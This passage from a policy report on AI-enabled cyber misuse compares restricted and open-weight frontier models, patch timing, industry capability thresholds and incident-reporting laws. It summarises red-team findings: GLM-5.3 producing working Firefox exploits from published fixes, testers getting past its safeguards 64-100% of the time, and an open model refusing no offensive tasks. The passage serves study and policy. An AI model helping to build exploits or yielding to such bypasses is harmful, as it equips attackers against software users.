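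Sources differ on whether GLM-5.3 was already as dangerous as Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI's lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though it may still be right. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 was far from reliable. Perhaps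 it could do the same kinds of thing as Mythos Preview, but less often.

Kimi K3.1 Pro makes the dispute less important. It matched Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model than Mythos Preview, and anyone could download it by November. The second premise was therefore true of Mythos Preview for five to seven months and is now false.

Later events tested how much the restriction had mattered. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. By 30 October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this but was nervous about it. The NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks dates from September, just after Z.ai published the weights. Attackers were also adopting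 new agent frameworks then, so the timing alone can't show that the model was responsible.

### What half a year can buy

During the delay, defenders can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with the same model. The benefit depends on how fast they work. If they repaired 5% of the remaining flaws each month, they would have fixed 19% after four months and 30% after seven. If they repaired 20% a month, they would have fixed 59% after four months, so in this example faster patching helps more than three extra months of delay.

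The real figures for open-source software are closer to the slow case. In Glasswing's first seven months, about as long as Epoch AI's lag, maintainers patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Companies that own their code did much better.

Defenders can also lose a head start between writing a fix and installing it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more, because the researchers spent over $100,000 in total, including on building their test environment. They spent a similar amount on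 Google's Chrome and failed.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is fast for most software but still slower than the model. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install. Without such changes, giving defenders early access partly defeats its purpose.

A delay has almost no benefit for most other entries. The university phishing experiment used small open-weight models that were already well behind the best available, and the propagandists in recent threat reports needed only competent prose.

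### Can anyone enforce it?

A company that hosts its own model can monitor its customers and improve its safeguards over time. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses this control, because people can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of further testing and first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Those figures come from a competitor, but independent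 testers got similar results with other open models. The non-profit SaferAI recorded no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

After a model is released, access to the hardware needed to run it can still be restricted. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters, far too large for an ordinary home computer, so most people who use it must rent hardware or pay a hosting company. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies renting out computing power could check their customers, as many already do to comply with US trade restrictions. These checks would also only delay misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or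 less.

### The cost to defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the Mythos approach. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not only a few partners chosen by closed-model companies. This is the best argument against restricting access, and Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model to investigate its breach supports it. Open models are also cheaper, which matters more to a volunteer project than to a bank. In AISI's tests, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

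The argument is weaker for finding flaws than for responding to attacks, because volunteer projects like curl get enough reports but don't have enough people to write patches.

Carlini and colleagues argue for restriction but accept part of Z.ai's point. When programmers first ran fuzzers (tools that bombard a program with random input to make it crash) on a large scale, people feared that attackers would benefit. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard means of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become one too, after a dangerous period. If they are right, restrictions on cyber skills should be temporary, and a scheme that admits large companies but excludes competent small teams wastes much of the time it gains for defenders.

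### Where companies draw the line

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" level of cyber capability that triggers stronger safeguards. A model reaches this level if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in practice. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

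Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets its level at the point where a model gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower alert threshold gives early warning. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached that threshold but not the level itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal cyber threshold when the company withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic said the policy had not required the decision. The best-known restriction of the year therefore came from a judgement about one model. Neither of the other two definitions includes a number that an outsider could check.

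OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. Under OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, people verify their identity and companies can apply for their teams. Approved defenders can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI made more permissive in June. Anthropic reserves Mythos for organisations that apply. Both schemes still depend on monitoring, because a verified customer could misuse the model.

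Spear phishing, non-consensual imagery and ordinary fraud have no comparable threshold. Companies forbid them in their usage rules regardless of the model's ability, which makes sense for harms that weak models can already cause. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework's tracked categories in 2025. Google, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation, which could cover mass content and hidden steering if the harm were severe enough.

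### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents.

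SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risks, which by its definition must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Losses in all the complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025 totaled $893 million, so a year of reported AI fraud in the United States would fall short of that threshold even if it were one crime. The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In most of the intrusions Anthropic has described, people chose the targets and reviewed the results, so that clause might not cover a similar attack even if it were disastrous.

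The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, rights or property. Such harm could include fraud or sexual imagery, provided the developer learns of the case and can connect it to its model, which is usually not possible with open weights. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) argued while the code was still a draft that openly released models challenge existing regulatory approaches.

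### The best-supported stage for each misuse

The evidence mostly favours the later stages, as Anderljung and Hazell expected, though it is thin for several entries.

| Misuse | Stage with most evidence | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing and fraud | Reducing damage | The FBI credits its programme for reaching victims early with cutting potential losses by over $500 million |
| Vulnerability discovery | Reducing damage, by patching | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox version; open-source projects are much slower |
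| Malicious code | Stopping delivery | Only 12 of 405 AI-linked samples had reached computers in actual use, though no one has shown which defences stopped the rest |
| Whole intrusions | Stopping delivery, by basic security | The NCSC judged that good practice would have prevented nearly all recent AI-assisted attacks, but strong models have since beaten better simulated defences |
| Mass content | Stopping delivery | Audience depended far more on existing accounts and outlets than on the amount written |
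| Non-consensual imagery | Limiting ability and access | Sexual images from Grok's public account probably fell after X's restrictions; removal by platforms has a poor record |
| Delegated decisions | None yet | Labels had no significant effect in one experiment, and audits remain largely untested |
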